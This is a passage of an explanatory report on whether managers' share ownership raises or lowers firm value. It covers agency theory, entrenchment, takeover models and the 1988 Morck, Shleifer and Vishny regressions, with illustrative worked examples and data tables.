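# Managerial share ownership, entrenchment and firm value

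## Who owns a large company, who runs it, and how researchers measure both

Managerial ownership, also called insider ownership, is the percentage of a company's shares that its officers and directors hold. Officers run the company from day to day. Directors sit on the board, which appoints the officers and can dismiss them. Corporate governance is the set of arrangements by which investors keep some control over the people spending their money. Economists who study it have argued for decades about whether a company is worth more when its insiders own more of it. Much of the argument goes back to *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988), in which Morck, Shleifer and Vishny reported that as the directors' stake increased, the value of large American firms first rose, then fell, then rose slightly.

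### Owners who do not manage

A shopkeeper who owns the whole shop bears the full loss from working less or buying an extravagant desk. In most large companies, thousands of shareholders supply the money, and hired managers decide how to spend it. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control and usually trace its study to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, a 1932 book by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means.

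In 1776, long before Berle and Means, Adam Smith doubted that directors would watch over other people's money as carefully as partners watch over their own. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, sort the complaints since then into four kinds. Managers may work too little, spend company money on their own comfort and prestige, expand the company just to run something bigger, or divert its wealth to themselves. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. Berle and Means feared diversion most and looked to the law to stop it.

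A year before the book, Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished between interests in an enterprise and powers over it, both of which the word "owner" can cover. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interests and a guardian has the powers. His extreme case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929, its largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock, its twenty largest together held 2.7%, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1%. Such small shareholders could skip the annual election, attend and cast their few votes, or sign a proxy, a form that gave their votes to a committee the managers had picked, so in practice the managers chose their own successors.

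Management control was less common than Berle and Means's language of "revolution" implied. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, notes that they classed 88 of the 200 largest non-financial companies as under management control, but had direct evidence for only 21 of those that no shareholder owned 20% or more. A federal inquiry with legal powers to collect the data reported in 1940 that only 61 of the top 200 lacked a controlling owner. Management control became the American norm only after the Second World War.

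Institutional investors such as pension funds and mutual funds now hold 47% of the equity of listed companies worldwide (OECD, 2025), so the scattered individuals of 1929 are no longer the typical shareholders. Cheffins argues that the old description still fits large American companies because most institutions, especially index funds, are also passive. It often does not fit companies elsewhere. Londero notes in *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving* that the three largest shareholders control more than half the equity in nearly half of the world's listed companies.

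### What a share confers

An ordinary share carries cash-flow rights, which are a claim on dividends and on whatever is left if the company is sold or wound up. It also carries voting rights, which are a say in electing directors and in certain large decisions such as mergers. Under a one-share, one-vote rule, a chief executive with 3% of the shares has 3% of both.

A pyramid is one way to break that link. Someone who owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a railroad, controls the railroad with about 26% of its equity, and each further layer roughly halves that share. Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers used pyramids to control eight major railroads, with assets of more than two billion dollars, on an investment of less than twenty million.

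The more common device today is to issue two classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Before its 2026 share offering, the rocket company SpaceX filed plans for one class with ten votes a share and another with one. Fortune (2026) reported that under these plans its founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, would have 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, and that only a vote of the ten-vote shares, which he controls, could remove him. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that buyers of the one-vote shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew. Sixty percent of the countries in Londero's comparison now allow shares with unequal votes, up from 44% in 2020.

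Most research on managerial ownership uses the percentage of shares managers hold to measure both their voting rights and their cash-flow rights. This is reasonable for companies with a single class of stock but works poorly for others. Morck and colleagues cite an earlier study of 45 large companies with two classes of stock, where top managers held a median of 56.9% of the votes and 24% of the cash-flow rights.

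### How a manager can lose the job

The board can dismiss a chief executive at any time, but may be reluctant to if the chief executive chose most of its members. Shareholders who disagree with the board can try to replace it in a proxy fight, a campaign to collect other shareholders' votes. Means describes one from 1929. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, and would not let him use the company's system for collecting shareholders' votes. Rockefeller then canvassed the shareholders himself, at considerable expense, and won with 59% of all votes outstanding. Means wondered whether anyone less rich or less famous could have won, particularly since those in control can charge their defence costs to the company.

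In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from shareholders over the managers' objections. If it wins a majority of the votes, it can install a new board, which can replace the managers. The bidder's motive is profit, since a company whose managers have depressed its share price by running it badly is worth more under different ones. Ma and Shleifer note that 143 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, lost their independence in the takeover boom of the 1980s.

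Managers also face pressures that don't depend on votes. A company that wastes money loses customers to rivals with lower costs, and managers with a record of waste have trouble finding their next job. Lenders can impose conditions on a loan and, if the company breaks them, demand repayment or push it into bankruptcy. Courts can punish outright self-dealing. In this report, "outside discipline" means all of these pressures, as well as votes and takeovers. Owning shares helps a manager in a board election or against a hostile bid, but it gives little protection against lower-cost rivals or a loan that has come due.

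### Tobin's Q

Researchers who study how ownership relates to firm value take their ownership figures from company filings, but their definitions vary. Morck and colleagues add up the board's holdings but miss any director with less than 0.2% of the shares. *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value* (McConnell and Servaes, 1990) counts officers' holdings as well as directors'.

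Value is harder, because a big company is worth more than a small one whoever runs it. The usual answer is Tobin's Q, after the economist James Tobin:

Q = market value of the firm ÷ replacement cost of its assets

A hypothetical manufacturer has 100 million shares trading at $9, so its common stock is worth $900 million. It also has preferred stock (shares with a fixed dividend) worth $50 million and debt worth $250 million. The total market value of these claims is $1,200 million. Replacing its plant and inventory would cost $1,000 million. Investors value the company at 1.2 times that amount, so its Q is 1.2.

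A Q above 1 may owe nothing to the company's present managers. Suppose a company's plant and stock would cost $1 billion to replace, and it holds patents that investors value at $400 million, from research finished before the present managers arrived. Without the patents, the business would be worth $800 million, less than the replacement cost. With them, it is worth $1.2 billion, so its Q is 1.2 despite rather poor management. A famous brand also raises Q, as does a monopoly that lets a company overcharge, or the prospect of fast growth in a young industry. Morck and colleagues call Q a "very noisy signal" of management performance but use it because they want to explain value.

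*A General Equilibrium Approach To Monetary Theory* (Tobin, 1969) uses the ratio to help explain investment: when existing capital sells for more than it costs to produce, people have a reason to produce more of it. In *The Misuse of Tobin's Q*, Bartlett and Partnoy (2018) object to the ratio's later use as a score for corporate governance. They object most to the version common in later studies, which uses the book value of assets, the figure in the company's accounts, instead of replacement cost. Accounts leave out many intangible assets, so for a company rich in them the denominator is too small and the ratio too high. When they reran one influential governance study with an alternative measure of Q, the associations it had found between governance and value no longer held.

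The effect of this noise depends on whether it is related to ownership. If patents and brands were unrelated to who owns a company, they would make any relation between ownership and Q harder to detect but would not bias it. But founders often keep large stakes in young companies with good prospects, so a high Q and a high insider stake would appear together there even if the stake had no effect on Q.

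### Slopes, controls and R-squared

A chart can show each company as a dot, with managerial ownership along the bottom and Q up the side. A linear regression finds the straight line closest to the dots, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them. The slope is the line's steepness. A slope of 0.02 means that companies whose insiders own one percentage point more have, on average, a Q that is 0.02 higher. This is a difference between companies, and it doesn't show what would happen if one company gave its managers another 1%. Each slope has a standard error, which measures how far chance in the choice of sample could have moved it. By convention, a slope is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

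A control variable is another feature of the companies, typically size, that the researcher includes in the same regression. Ten percent of a small company costs far less than ten percent of a large one, so insiders tend to own larger fractions of small companies, and small companies may have unusual Qs for reasons unrelated to ownership. With size in the regression, the slope on ownership reflects differences among companies of similar size. Morck and colleagues control for size, debt, research spending and advertising, as do McConnell and Servaes. Researchers can't control for features they haven't measured, which is a serious limit when the missing feature is the quality of a company's prospects.

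R-squared is the fraction of the variation in Q that the regression accounts for, from 0 to 1. A regression with an R-squared of 0.03 does not account for 97% of the variation. Its slope can still be correct, since a real effect can be small compared with everything else that affects a company's value. A high R-squared is not evidence about ownership if most of it comes from the controls.

### Lines that bend

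A straight line has one slope, so it cannot show firm value rising over one range of ownership and falling over another. Researchers commonly use one of two methods that allow the slope to change.

The piecewise-linear form joins several straight segments at break points that the researcher picks. Morck and colleagues put breaks at 5% and 25% and split each company's board ownership into three parts: the part up to 5%, the part between 5% and 25%, and the part above 25%. A board with 27% scores 5, 20 and 2. Each part then gets its own slope. With invented slopes of 0.04, −0.005 and 0.01 per percentage point, this board's predicted Q differs from that of a board with no shares by

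(5 × 0.04) − (20 × 0.005) + (2 × 0.01) = 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12

The quadratic form uses a smooth curve instead. With m for managerial ownership as a fraction of the shares and c for the predicted Q at zero ownership,

Q = c + a·m + b·m²

If a is positive and b is negative, the first term raises Q and the second lowers it, slightly at low ownership and by increasing amounts as ownership rises. The slope of the curve is a + 2b·m, which is zero at the peak, so the peak is at m = −a/(2b). With a = 1.6 and b = −2, that is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4, or 40% ownership. McConnell and Servaes call this turning point the "inflection point".

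Two researchers with identical data could report different turning points because they fitted different functional forms. A quadratic can turn only once and is symmetric around that turn, so the many companies with small insider stakes help to determine its shape at 60% ownership, where there may be hardly any companies. A piecewise line can turn at every break, but a badly placed break can hide a turn or shift it.

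### The puzzle

As a manager's stake in a company grows from 1% to 10% and then to 40%, the manager bears more of the loss from any waste and so has more reason to avoid it. But the manager also gains votes with which to defeat a hostile bid or keep a friendly board, and so has less to fear from wasting. Morck and colleagues concede that theory alone cannot predict which effect is stronger at a given level of ownership. A founder or a forceful personality may be impossible to remove even with hardly any shares, and past some point more votes may add no protection. Value could therefore rise with ownership, fall with it, or change direction. The answer has to come from data on real companies, where managers and investors chose the stakes themselves, often taking into account what the company was worth.

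## Why a larger stake might first help shareholders and then harm them

A manager who owns more of the firm tends to waste less of its value, which is called the incentive effect. Entrenchment is a manager's protection from dismissal, takeover or other discipline, whatever its source. Together, the two can make the firm's value rise and then fall as the manager's stake grows, though neither does so alone. A separate mechanism, in which the manager's stake changes the price a hostile bidder has to pay, can produce the same pattern.

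### The manager's share of a wasted dollar

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) starts with a manager who owns all of a company and spends some of its money on personal comforts, such as a well-appointed office, purchases from friends or a bigger computer than the business needs. A sole owner gives up a dollar of personal wealth for each dollar spent this way, and stops when the next dollar of comforts would be worth less to them than the dollar itself.

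If this owner sells 5% of the shares, a dollar spent on carpet costs the manager 95 cents and the new shareholders five. The manager will therefore buy some comforts worth only 96 or 97 cents on the dollar, which a sole owner would have refused. In general, if the manager owns a fraction α (alpha) of the shares, each wasted dollar costs the manager α dollars. The manager gains from any comfort worth more than 50 cents on the dollar when α = 0.5, and more than one cent when α = 0.01. Waste falls as α rises, so the value of the firm rises all the way to full ownership.

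Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably over effort rather than comforts, because a manager with a small claim on the profits has little reason to search for new ventures or learn about a new technology. This loss is harder to find than spending on an expensive office because the accounts don't record ventures that managers never looked for.

The outside shareholders do not necessarily bear the cost. If they foresee how the manager will behave after the sale, they pay less for their shares. Write V′ for the value of the firm once the manager has adjusted to owning only α of it. Outsiders pay (1 − α)V′ for their part, and the manager keeps shares worth αV′, so the manager's total wealth after the sale is

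(1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′

The seller bears the whole fall in the firm's value, from its value under a sole owner to V′. A founder about to sell shares therefore has a reason to accept limits on later waste, such as audits and budget restrictions. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the shareholders spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on guarantees of good behaviour ("bonding"), and the loss that remains despite both.

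Even if full ownership removes the conflict, few managers are rich enough to buy a large company, and borrowing the money creates a different problem. In Jensen and Meckling's example, an entrepreneur puts in $10,000 and asks lenders for $100 million. The entrepreneur would be tempted by long shots, because the owner takes most of the winnings if one succeeds and the lenders take most of the loss if it fails. Agency costs come with raising more money than the founder has. Jensen and Meckling warn against calling this inefficient merely because a world without such costs would be better.

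Their model rules out entrenchment by assuming that the outside shares carry no votes. Outsiders cannot vote the manager out at any level of α, so a larger stake cannot make the job safer. In a footnote, they leave the value of the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper. Less formally, they note that the losses will be larger where the manager is costly to replace. If votes make a manager harder to replace, a larger stake also has a second effect, which lowers firm value.

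### Who approves the manager's plans

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, ask how organisations survive when the people making the decisions bear little of the financial result. They group the four steps of a decision into "decision management" (proposing it and carrying it out) and "decision control" (approving it, and monitoring the result and setting the rewards). In a large company, managers do most of the decision management, and the board has the final say over approval and monitoring.

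Outside shareholders have little protection when the same people propose, approve, carry out and monitor decisions. A chief executive who wants to buy a friend's business, for example, could propose the purchase, approve it and later judge its success. Small firms often avoid this problem by having no outside shareholders, or only relatives and business associates who have other ways of keeping the manager honest. Fama and Jensen identify two drawbacks of this arrangement. The owners have too much of their wealth in one business, which makes them wary of worthwhile but risky projects, and the firm must choose its managers for their wealth as well as their skill.

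A large company with many shareholders needs checks from outside the management. The share price continuously reflects investors' judgement of the managers' decisions. Outside directors, many of whom run other organisations, have reputations to protect. If the board fails, there is still the takeover market, which Fama and Jensen describe as a "court of last resort". Competition from other firms is a limited check because a wasteful company can survive if its rivals waste as much, as Jensen and Meckling point out.

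Fama and Jensen support their argument by comparing companies with other kinds of organisation. Nobody can buy a private university or a charity, so its managers need not fear a takeover. The boards of these organisations consist largely of donors and generally include few managers with votes, whereas company boards freely include senior managers. Mutual fund investors can withdraw their money on demand, and the board matters less in these funds. Organisations that lack one check on managers therefore seem to rely more on another. Although this comparison of general features is not a statistical test, it gives some reason to think that removing a check does damage unless something replaces it.

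They expect a company to suffer in the competition for survival if one manager dominates both making and checking decisions. They also think such cases are rarer than they look. They argue that an apparently dominant chief executive is more often someone who works well with the board, and that the financial press regularly reports boards removing such executives.

These arguments don't refer to a particular percentage of shares. Morck and colleagues connected them to ownership, citing Fama and Jensen along with the economist Harold Demsetz. They argued that a manager with enough votes can guarantee his own employment at an attractive salary. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the manager's shares help elect the directors who are supposed to approve his plans, so his votes can join functions that ought to be separate. Morck and colleagues called this the entrenchment hypothesis and Jensen and Meckling's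 argument the convergence-of-interest hypothesis, and both apply to the same block of ordinary shares.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and do not come from real companies.

A firm is worth 100 if its manager diverts nothing. Diverting an amount d costs the firm d and gives the manager a private gain of

d − d²/100

The first few units are worth nearly their full cost to the manager, and later ones are worth less, as a second company jet would be. The manager also loses αd through the fall in the value of the manager's own shares, and so chooses d to make d − d²/100 − αd as large as possible. One more unit of diversion adds 1 − d/50 to the private gain and costs α. The manager stops where the two are equal, which gives

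d = 50(1 − α)

A manager without shares tries to divert 50, one with a quarter of the shares tries to divert 37.5, and a sole owner diverts nothing.

Now suppose that outside discipline from directors, bidders and courts undoes 80% of the diversion as long as the manager owns no more than 5% of the shares. Above 5%, the manager's votes begin to hinder these outsiders, and the proportion they undo falls evenly to zero at 25%. The 80% can be read as the chance that outsiders discover the plan and reverse all of it, leaving the manager with neither a gain nor a loss. The manager then chooses the same d as before, because the choice matters only if the plan goes undiscovered.

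The firm is worth 100 minus the diversion that outsiders fail to undo. The last column of the table shows what it would be worth if a larger stake brought no protection, so that outsiders always undid 80% of the diversion.

| Manager's stake | Attempted diversion | Proportion outsiders undo | Firm value | Firm value if outsiders always undo 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 80% | 90 | 90 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 80% | 90.5 | 90.5 |
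| 15% | 42.5 | 40% | 74.5 | 91.5 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 0% | 62.5 | 92.5 |
| 60% | 20 | 0% | 80 | 96 |

The manager with a 25% stake tries to divert less than the manager with 5%, yet the firm is worth 28 less. If discipline were held constant, the incentive effect of a larger stake would raise the firm's value throughout the table. The fall in value therefore comes from lost discipline.

The firm's value falls steeply just above 5% because the firm loses more from weaker outside discipline than it saves from reduced diversion. One more percentage point of ownership reduces attempted diversion by 0.5, but outsiders would have undone most of that anyway, so the firm saves only 0.1. The extra point also reduces the proportion of diversion that outsiders undo by four percentage points. With attempted diversion at about 47.5, this costs the firm 1.9. Beyond 25%, outsiders no longer undo any diversion,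 so each further point saves the firm the full 0.5. The firm's value recovers, but it does not return to 90.5 until the manager owns 81% of the shares.

Cash-flow rights reduce how much the manager tries to divert, while voting rights can protect the manager from discipline. Suppose the company has two classes of shares and only the manager's votes weaken discipline. A manager with 25% of the cash-flow rights and 5% of the votes tries to divert 37.5, but outsiders undo 80% of it, so the firm is worth 92.5. A manager with 5% of the cash-flow rights and 25% of the votes tries to divert 47.5 and outsiders undo none of it, so the firm is worth 52.5. Morck and colleagues note that an entrenched manager who owns part of the firm will perhaps indulge less than one with the same control and no claim on the profits. In the example, the firm is worth 62.5 under an entrenched manager with a quarter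 of the cash-flow rights and 50 under one with none.

The size of the fall depends on how well outside discipline worked when the manager's stake was small. If outsiders undo only 20% of diversion at stakes up to 5%, and this share again falls evenly to zero at 25%, the firm is worth 62 at 5%, 61.75 at 15% and 62.5 at 25%. Value barely falls between 5% and 15% because there was little discipline for the manager's votes to remove. On this reasoning, a large fall should appear only where boards and bidders are good at restraining managers with small stakes. Where boards rarely dismiss anyone and hostile bids do not occur, value might simply rise with ownership from a low starting point.

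The example does not fully match the 1988 finding. In the example, firm value rises five times as steeply above 25% ownership as below 5%, because the incentive effect matters most when nothing else restrains the manager. Morck and colleagues found a steeper rise below 5% and only a slight one above 25%. The example would reproduce their pattern only if the first few percent of ownership changed a manager's behaviour much more than the next few, or if something other than incentives accounted for part of the early rise.

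### Who gains from entrenchment

A manager can profit from buying more shares even when the purchase lowers the firm's value. Suppose the manager in the example, who owns 5% of the firm, buys another 20% at the old price, when the firm is worth 90.5. The new shares cost 18.1 and are soon worth 12.5, a loss of 5.6, and the original holding loses another 1.4. But the manager's private gain from diversion, allowing for the chance that outsiders reverse it, rises from about 5 to about 23.4. Overall, the manager gains more than 11, while the remaining shareholders, who hold 75% of the firm, lose 21.

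A founder selling shares for the first time is in the opposite position, because the buyers can anticipate diversion. Suppose a sole owner plans to keep 25% and sell the rest. If nobody will be able to undo diversion after the sale, the founder ends up with wealth of 62.5 and private gains of about 23.4, for a total of 85.9. If the founder can credibly give outsiders the power to undo 80% of any diversion, wealth rises to 92.5 and private gains fall to about 4.7, for a total of 97.2. The founder therefore does better by accepting this discipline before the sale, but would benefit from escaping it once the buyers have paid.

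This change of interest is a reason to put protections in the company's charter at the start, rather than trusting the founder to respect them later. It also limits the argument about foresighted buyers. Buyers can pay less for shares if they expect entrenchment, but if the manager adds to a small stake years later, existing shareholders take the loss.

### A stake that raises the price of a takeover

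Bargaining over a takeover can also make firm value rise and then fall as the managers' stake grows, even if the amount they waste doesn't change. This idea comes from *Managerial control of voting rights* (Stulz, 1988). *Topic 6*, a set of lecture notes on capital structure and takeovers, works through a simplified version in which the company earns the same amount whoever controls it. A bidder wants control for private reasons, such as the prestige of running the company, and needs half of the shares to get it. The present managers never sell to the bidder, presumably because they too would lose something they get only from being in control.

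The bidder must therefore buy from the other shareholders. They own a fraction 1 − α of the company, so the proportion of their shares that the bidder has to win is

0.5 ÷ (1 − α)

If the managers own nothing, the bidder needs half of the shares. If they own 20%, the bidder needs 62.5% of the rest, and if they own 40%, it needs 83%. If they own 50%, the bidder needs all of the rest.

Some shareholders will sell at a lower price than others. The *Topic 6* notes suggest that tax could explain this. Someone who bought at $10 would owe more capital gains tax on a sale at $50 than someone who bought at $45. A bidder who needs only half of the outside shares can buy from the holders who will accept the least. A bidder who needs 83% must also satisfy most of the reluctant holders, and must pay the higher price for every share because everyone gets the same offer. The premium, the amount offered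 above the firm's value under its present managers, therefore rises with the managers' stake.

Shareholders benefit from a higher premium if a bidder pays it. But a bidder will make an offer only if control is worth at least that much, so bids become less likely as the premium rises. Before any bid, investors therefore care about the expected premium, which is the size of the premium multiplied by the chance of getting it.

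Another example with invented numbers shows how this produces a hump. Suppose a 20% premium wins half of the outside shares, and each further tenth of those shares raises the required premium by 12 percentage points. Suppose also that the highest premium a bidder will pay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 80%.

| Managers' stake | Outside shares the bidder must win | Premium needed | Chance of a bid | Expected premium |
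|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 35% | 56% | 19.7% |
| 25% | 66.7% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Up to a stake of 25%, the managers' refusal to sell benefits the other shareholders because it forces a bidder to pay more. Past 25%, it drives away too many bidders. The peak is at 25% only because of the numbers chosen, and it would move if bidders were keener or shareholders more reluctant to sell. The zero at 50% is more general. Summarising Stulz's model, McConnell and Servaes also report that once managers own half of the shares, the chance of a hostile takeover is zero and the firm's value is at its lowest.

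The early rise depends on shareholders having different prices at which they would sell. If they would all sell at the same price, a bidder could buy 83% of the outside shares at the same premium as 50%. The managers' stake would then make no difference until it reached half, when the chance of a bid would fall to zero.

Founders' interests change in the same way as in the discipline example. According to the *Topic 6* notes, a founder who is raising money will always sell more than half of the shares, so that a takeover stays possible and investors pay for the chance of a premium. Keeping more shares would make the founder's job safer, which the founder values, but it would mean giving up the money from selling them. After the sale, however, the founder wants any takeover bid to fail.

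### How far takeovers explain the value of votes

Takeovers may be an imperfect threat even to managers who own no shares. The same notes describe a 1980 argument by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. Suppose a bidder could raise a company's value from $100 to $130 a share and offers $120. A small shareholder, whose decision will hardly affect the outcome, does better to keep the share, which will be worth $130 if the bid succeeds. If everyone reasons this way, the bid fails unless the bidder offers the full $130, which leaves no profit to cover the cost of bidding. A company's charter can reduce the problem by letting a successful bidder take some value from those who held out, for example by selling the company's assets cheaply to another firm that the bidder owns. Without such a remedy, there is less takeover discipline for a growing managerial stake to remove, and the company is closer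 to the version of the worked example in which outsiders undid only 20% of diversion.

Votes also seem to have value for reasons other than takeovers. In *The Voting Premium*, Levit (2026) objects to theories that attribute the extra price of voting shares almost entirely to contests for control. The price gap between voting and non-voting shares appears to be greatest in economies where such contests are rare, and it persists where the law requires bidders to treat both classes equally. Some companies' votes even seem to have a negative price, which is hard to explain with a model of competing bids. Although the objection is not aimed at Stulz's model in particular, it suggests that a theory based only on bids would miss part of what a manager's votes can do.

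Managers can increase their percentage of the votes without buying shares. If a manager owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the company borrows money to buy back and cancel 50 of the others, the manager's stake rises from 10% to 20%. Debt can therefore help decide who wins a fight for control. Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Control Contests and Capital Structure*, model how debt affects whether a challenger chooses a proxy fight or an offer for the shares, and who wins. In their model, the target's share price rises less after a successful proxy fight than after a successful offer.

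### Turning points and majority stakes

The theories differ in where they put the turning point, and in what they imply once managers own a majority.

| Theory | Turning point | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive effect alone (Jensen and Meckling) | None; value rises up to full ownership | Value keeps rising |
| Incentive effect with lost discipline | A peak where discipline starts to weaken, then a low where none is left | Value rises if the low came earlier |
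| Takeover premium alone (Stulz, simplified) | A peak somewhere below 50%, then a fall to the lowest value at 50% | Value stays flat, since no bid can succeed |

The entrenchment argument does not specify the ownership stake at which firm value peaks. The 5% and 25% in the worked example are assumptions, and another company might lose its outside discipline at quite different levels. For example, a manager with 20% of the shares may still be vulnerable if another investor owns 30%. If value drops sharply at a different stake in each company, the average across companies could decline gradually. Morck and colleagues cite a 1979 report that no firm whose insiders owned more than 30% had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover. This suggests that protection from hostile bids may be complete above 30%, but it does not show where that protection begins or what happens to other kinds of discipline.

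Stulz's model predicts that firm value has a single peak, when managers hold less than half of the shares, and is lowest when they hold 50%, because a bidder can then no longer buy enough shares to gain control. In the entrenchment account, extra votes may stop adding protection well before 50%, so value could begin to rise again at 25% or 30%, as it does in the worked example. The takeover premium alone would not easily explain a recovery that starts at 25%. A single peak at 40% would fit both Stulz's model and an entrenchment effect that set in late.

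Once managers own more than 50% of the shares, a larger stake can't make them much safer from a shareholder vote, but it still makes waste more expensive for them. The incentive effect should therefore raise firm value as their stake grows, though from a level already lowered by the loss of discipline. Stulz's model would also predict a rise if it included this effect. Morck and colleagues, however, take Fama and Jensen's argument to imply that firms with majority-owning managers should struggle to survive. That prediction concerns the number of such firms, so it could hold even if the survivors became more valuable as the managers' stake grew. Counting listed companies is a weak test of it because, as Morck and colleagues note, the New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have dispersed owners.

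In all three accounts, the manager's stake affects the firm's value. Demsetz argued in 1983, however, that owners choose stakes to suit each firm, in which case studies would find no relation between the two. Even if the stake does affect value, the shape of a curve is limited evidence about the mechanism. Differences in company law would be better evidence. If a country banned hostile bids but left boards free to dismiss managers, the hump in Stulz's model would disappear, but managers with large blocks of votes could still fill the board with their friends and escape dismissal. Non-voting shares would also help distinguish the theories, because giving a manager more of them strengthens the incentive effect without adding votes in a board election or against a bid.

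## The 1988 study of 371 large American firms

Theory does not specify the turning point, so Morck and colleagues treated their 1988 article partly as a description of the data and only partly as a test of the theories. In *Why are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?*, Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2018) call it the first paper to document that value rises with managerial ownership and then falls, and one of the most cited in corporate finance.

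### The firms and their boards

The ownership figures come from a December 1980 directory by Corporate Data Exchange, which listed the large shareholders of 456 Fortune 500 firms and identified those who sat on the board. Morck and colleagues could not calculate Q for 85 of these firms, mostly because they lacked a figure for the value of long-term debt, which left a sample of 371. The excluded firms were similar to those in the sample. Boards owned 12.0% of the excluded firms on average, against 10.6% of the others, and founding families ran about a quarter of the firms in each group.

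Board ownership averaged 10.6%, but a minority of very large stakes pulled that figure up, and the median was 3.4%. The whole board owned 1% or less in 103 firms and more than 20% in a fifth of the sample.

| Board's stake | Firms | Average Q |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible (no director above 0.2%) | 46 | 0.71 |
| Up to 5% | 171 | 0.88 |
| 5–10% | 38 | 1.00 |
| 10–15% | 27 | 0.89 |
| 15–20% | 15 | 0.99 |
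| 20–25% | 22 | 0.76 |
| 25–30% | 9 | 0.59 |
| 30–35% | 6 | 0.66 |
| 35–40% | 11 | 1.06 |
| 40–45% | 6 | 0.78 |
| 45–50% | 6 | 0.54 |
| Over 50% | 14 | 0.69 |

A "negligible" stake could still be worth a lot of money. The 46 firms in the top row had equity worth $5.7 billion on average, so a director could own $11 million of stock and count as owning none. Holderness (2003), in *A Survey of Blockholders and Corporate Control*, calls it an open question whether a manager's incentives depend on the percentage or the dollar amount.

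The average Q across the sample was 0.85, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms vary) of 0.67. A curve is hard to see in the raw averages because only 52 firms had boards that owned more than 25%, and one or two of these firms can move the average for a whole band. The 35–40% band, for example, has an average of 1.06, but it includes Hewlett-Packard, with a Q of 3.21, and the drug company Searle, with 1.72. The other nine firms in the band average about 0.75. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, had a Q of 2.58 and a board that owned between 60% and 65%. Without it, the average for firms with majority-owning boards drops from 0.69 to 0.54.

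### From three slopes to a curve

Industry differences could create a false link between board ownership and Q, for example if drug companies had both high Qs and large board stakes. Morck and colleagues therefore gave each industry its own baseline Q, in effect comparing each firm with others in its industry. They also controlled for size, debt, research and advertising. Their degrees of freedom imply about 79 industries, or fewer than five firms in each on average, and a firm that is the only one from its industry in the sample adds nothing to the estimated slopes.

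Morck, Shleifer and Vishny put the first break at 5% because American securities rules require shareholders to disclose a holding of that size, and because an earlier writer had treated it as the point where a stake stops being negligible. The break at 25% comes partly from Weston's observation about hostile takeovers. They concede that the theoretical case for these exact numbers is weak, and they chose them mainly because they fitted the data best of the pairs they tried. The usual standard errors are calculated as if the breaks had been fixed beforehand, so a researcher who uses the same firms to choose the breaks and then to test the slopes will be somewhat too confident in the slopes.

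With ownership as a fraction of the shares, the slopes are 6.17 up to 5%, −1.60 from 5% to 25%, and 0.794 above 25%. Dividing each by 100 gives the change in Q per percentage point, and so the change over each range:

0% to 5%: 5 × 0.0617 = +0.31

5% to 25%: 20 × −0.0160 = −0.32

25% to 65%: 40 × 0.00794 = +0.32

A firm whose directors own 5% of its shares has a predicted Q 0.31 higher than a similar firm whose directors own none. At 25% ownership, this gain has disappeared. Predicted Q does not return to its level at 5% ownership until directors own about 65%, and only four firms in the sample had boards that owned more than that.

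The first slope is three times its standard error, the second is two and a half times, and the third is 1.96 times, right at the conventional threshold for significance. Morck and colleagues also tested whether all three slopes are zero. Their test statistic was 3.77, above the 2.64 needed for significance at the 5% level and just below the 3.86 needed at 1%.

Ownership nevertheless explains very little of the difference in Q between firms. R-squared is about 0.02 without controls. It rises to 0.60 with them, but nearly all of the increase comes from industry and the other controls. Holderness reports that in Kole's 1995 reanalysis, which used three sources of ownership data, the ownership variables explained 0.9% to 2.2% of the variation in Q.

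The rise above 25% appears only when the regression controls for industry and the other differences between firms. Without these controls, the first two slopes change little, to 5.74 and −1.40, but the last falls to −0.05, which is practically flat.

### How firmly the data place the peak at 5%

Several other pairs of breaks fit almost as well. When Morck and colleagues moved the first break to 7.5%, R-squared fell from 0.595 to 0.593. Moving the second to 15%, 20% or 30% changed R-squared by only 0.001 or 0.002. The fit was clearly worse only with the first break at 2.5%. Q rose and then fell in all of these versions, but the final rise was smaller and no longer significant with the second break at 15% or 20%.

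They also fitted a more flexible line, with a break every five percentage points up to 35%, and got rather different results. Predicted Q rises by 0.35 between 0% and 5%, falls by 0.23 between 5% and 15%, rises by 0.24 between 15% and 20%, and falls by 0.54 between 20% and 25%. A board with 20% of the shares therefore has about the same predicted Q as a board with 5%. Of the changes after 5%, only the fall between 20% and 25% is statistically significant, and only 22 firms are in that range.

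The steady decline between 5% and 25% ownership in the main result may therefore be a straight line fitted to a less regular pattern, perhaps a bumpy plateau followed by a sharp fall. This matters for the explanation because managers' votes could plausibly start to protect them at around 20%, near the level at which Weston thought hostile bids stop succeeding, but it is much harder to see how they could do so at 6%.

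An earlier draft also put the peak further to the right. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Management Ownership and Corporate Performance*, used the same 371 firms but compared groups instead of fitting slopes. They chose 20% as the start of "high" ownership because they expected real entrenchment to set in somewhere between 20% and 30%. With the controls included, the groups differed as follows from firms with negligible board ownership:

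| Board's stake | Difference in Q |
|---|---|
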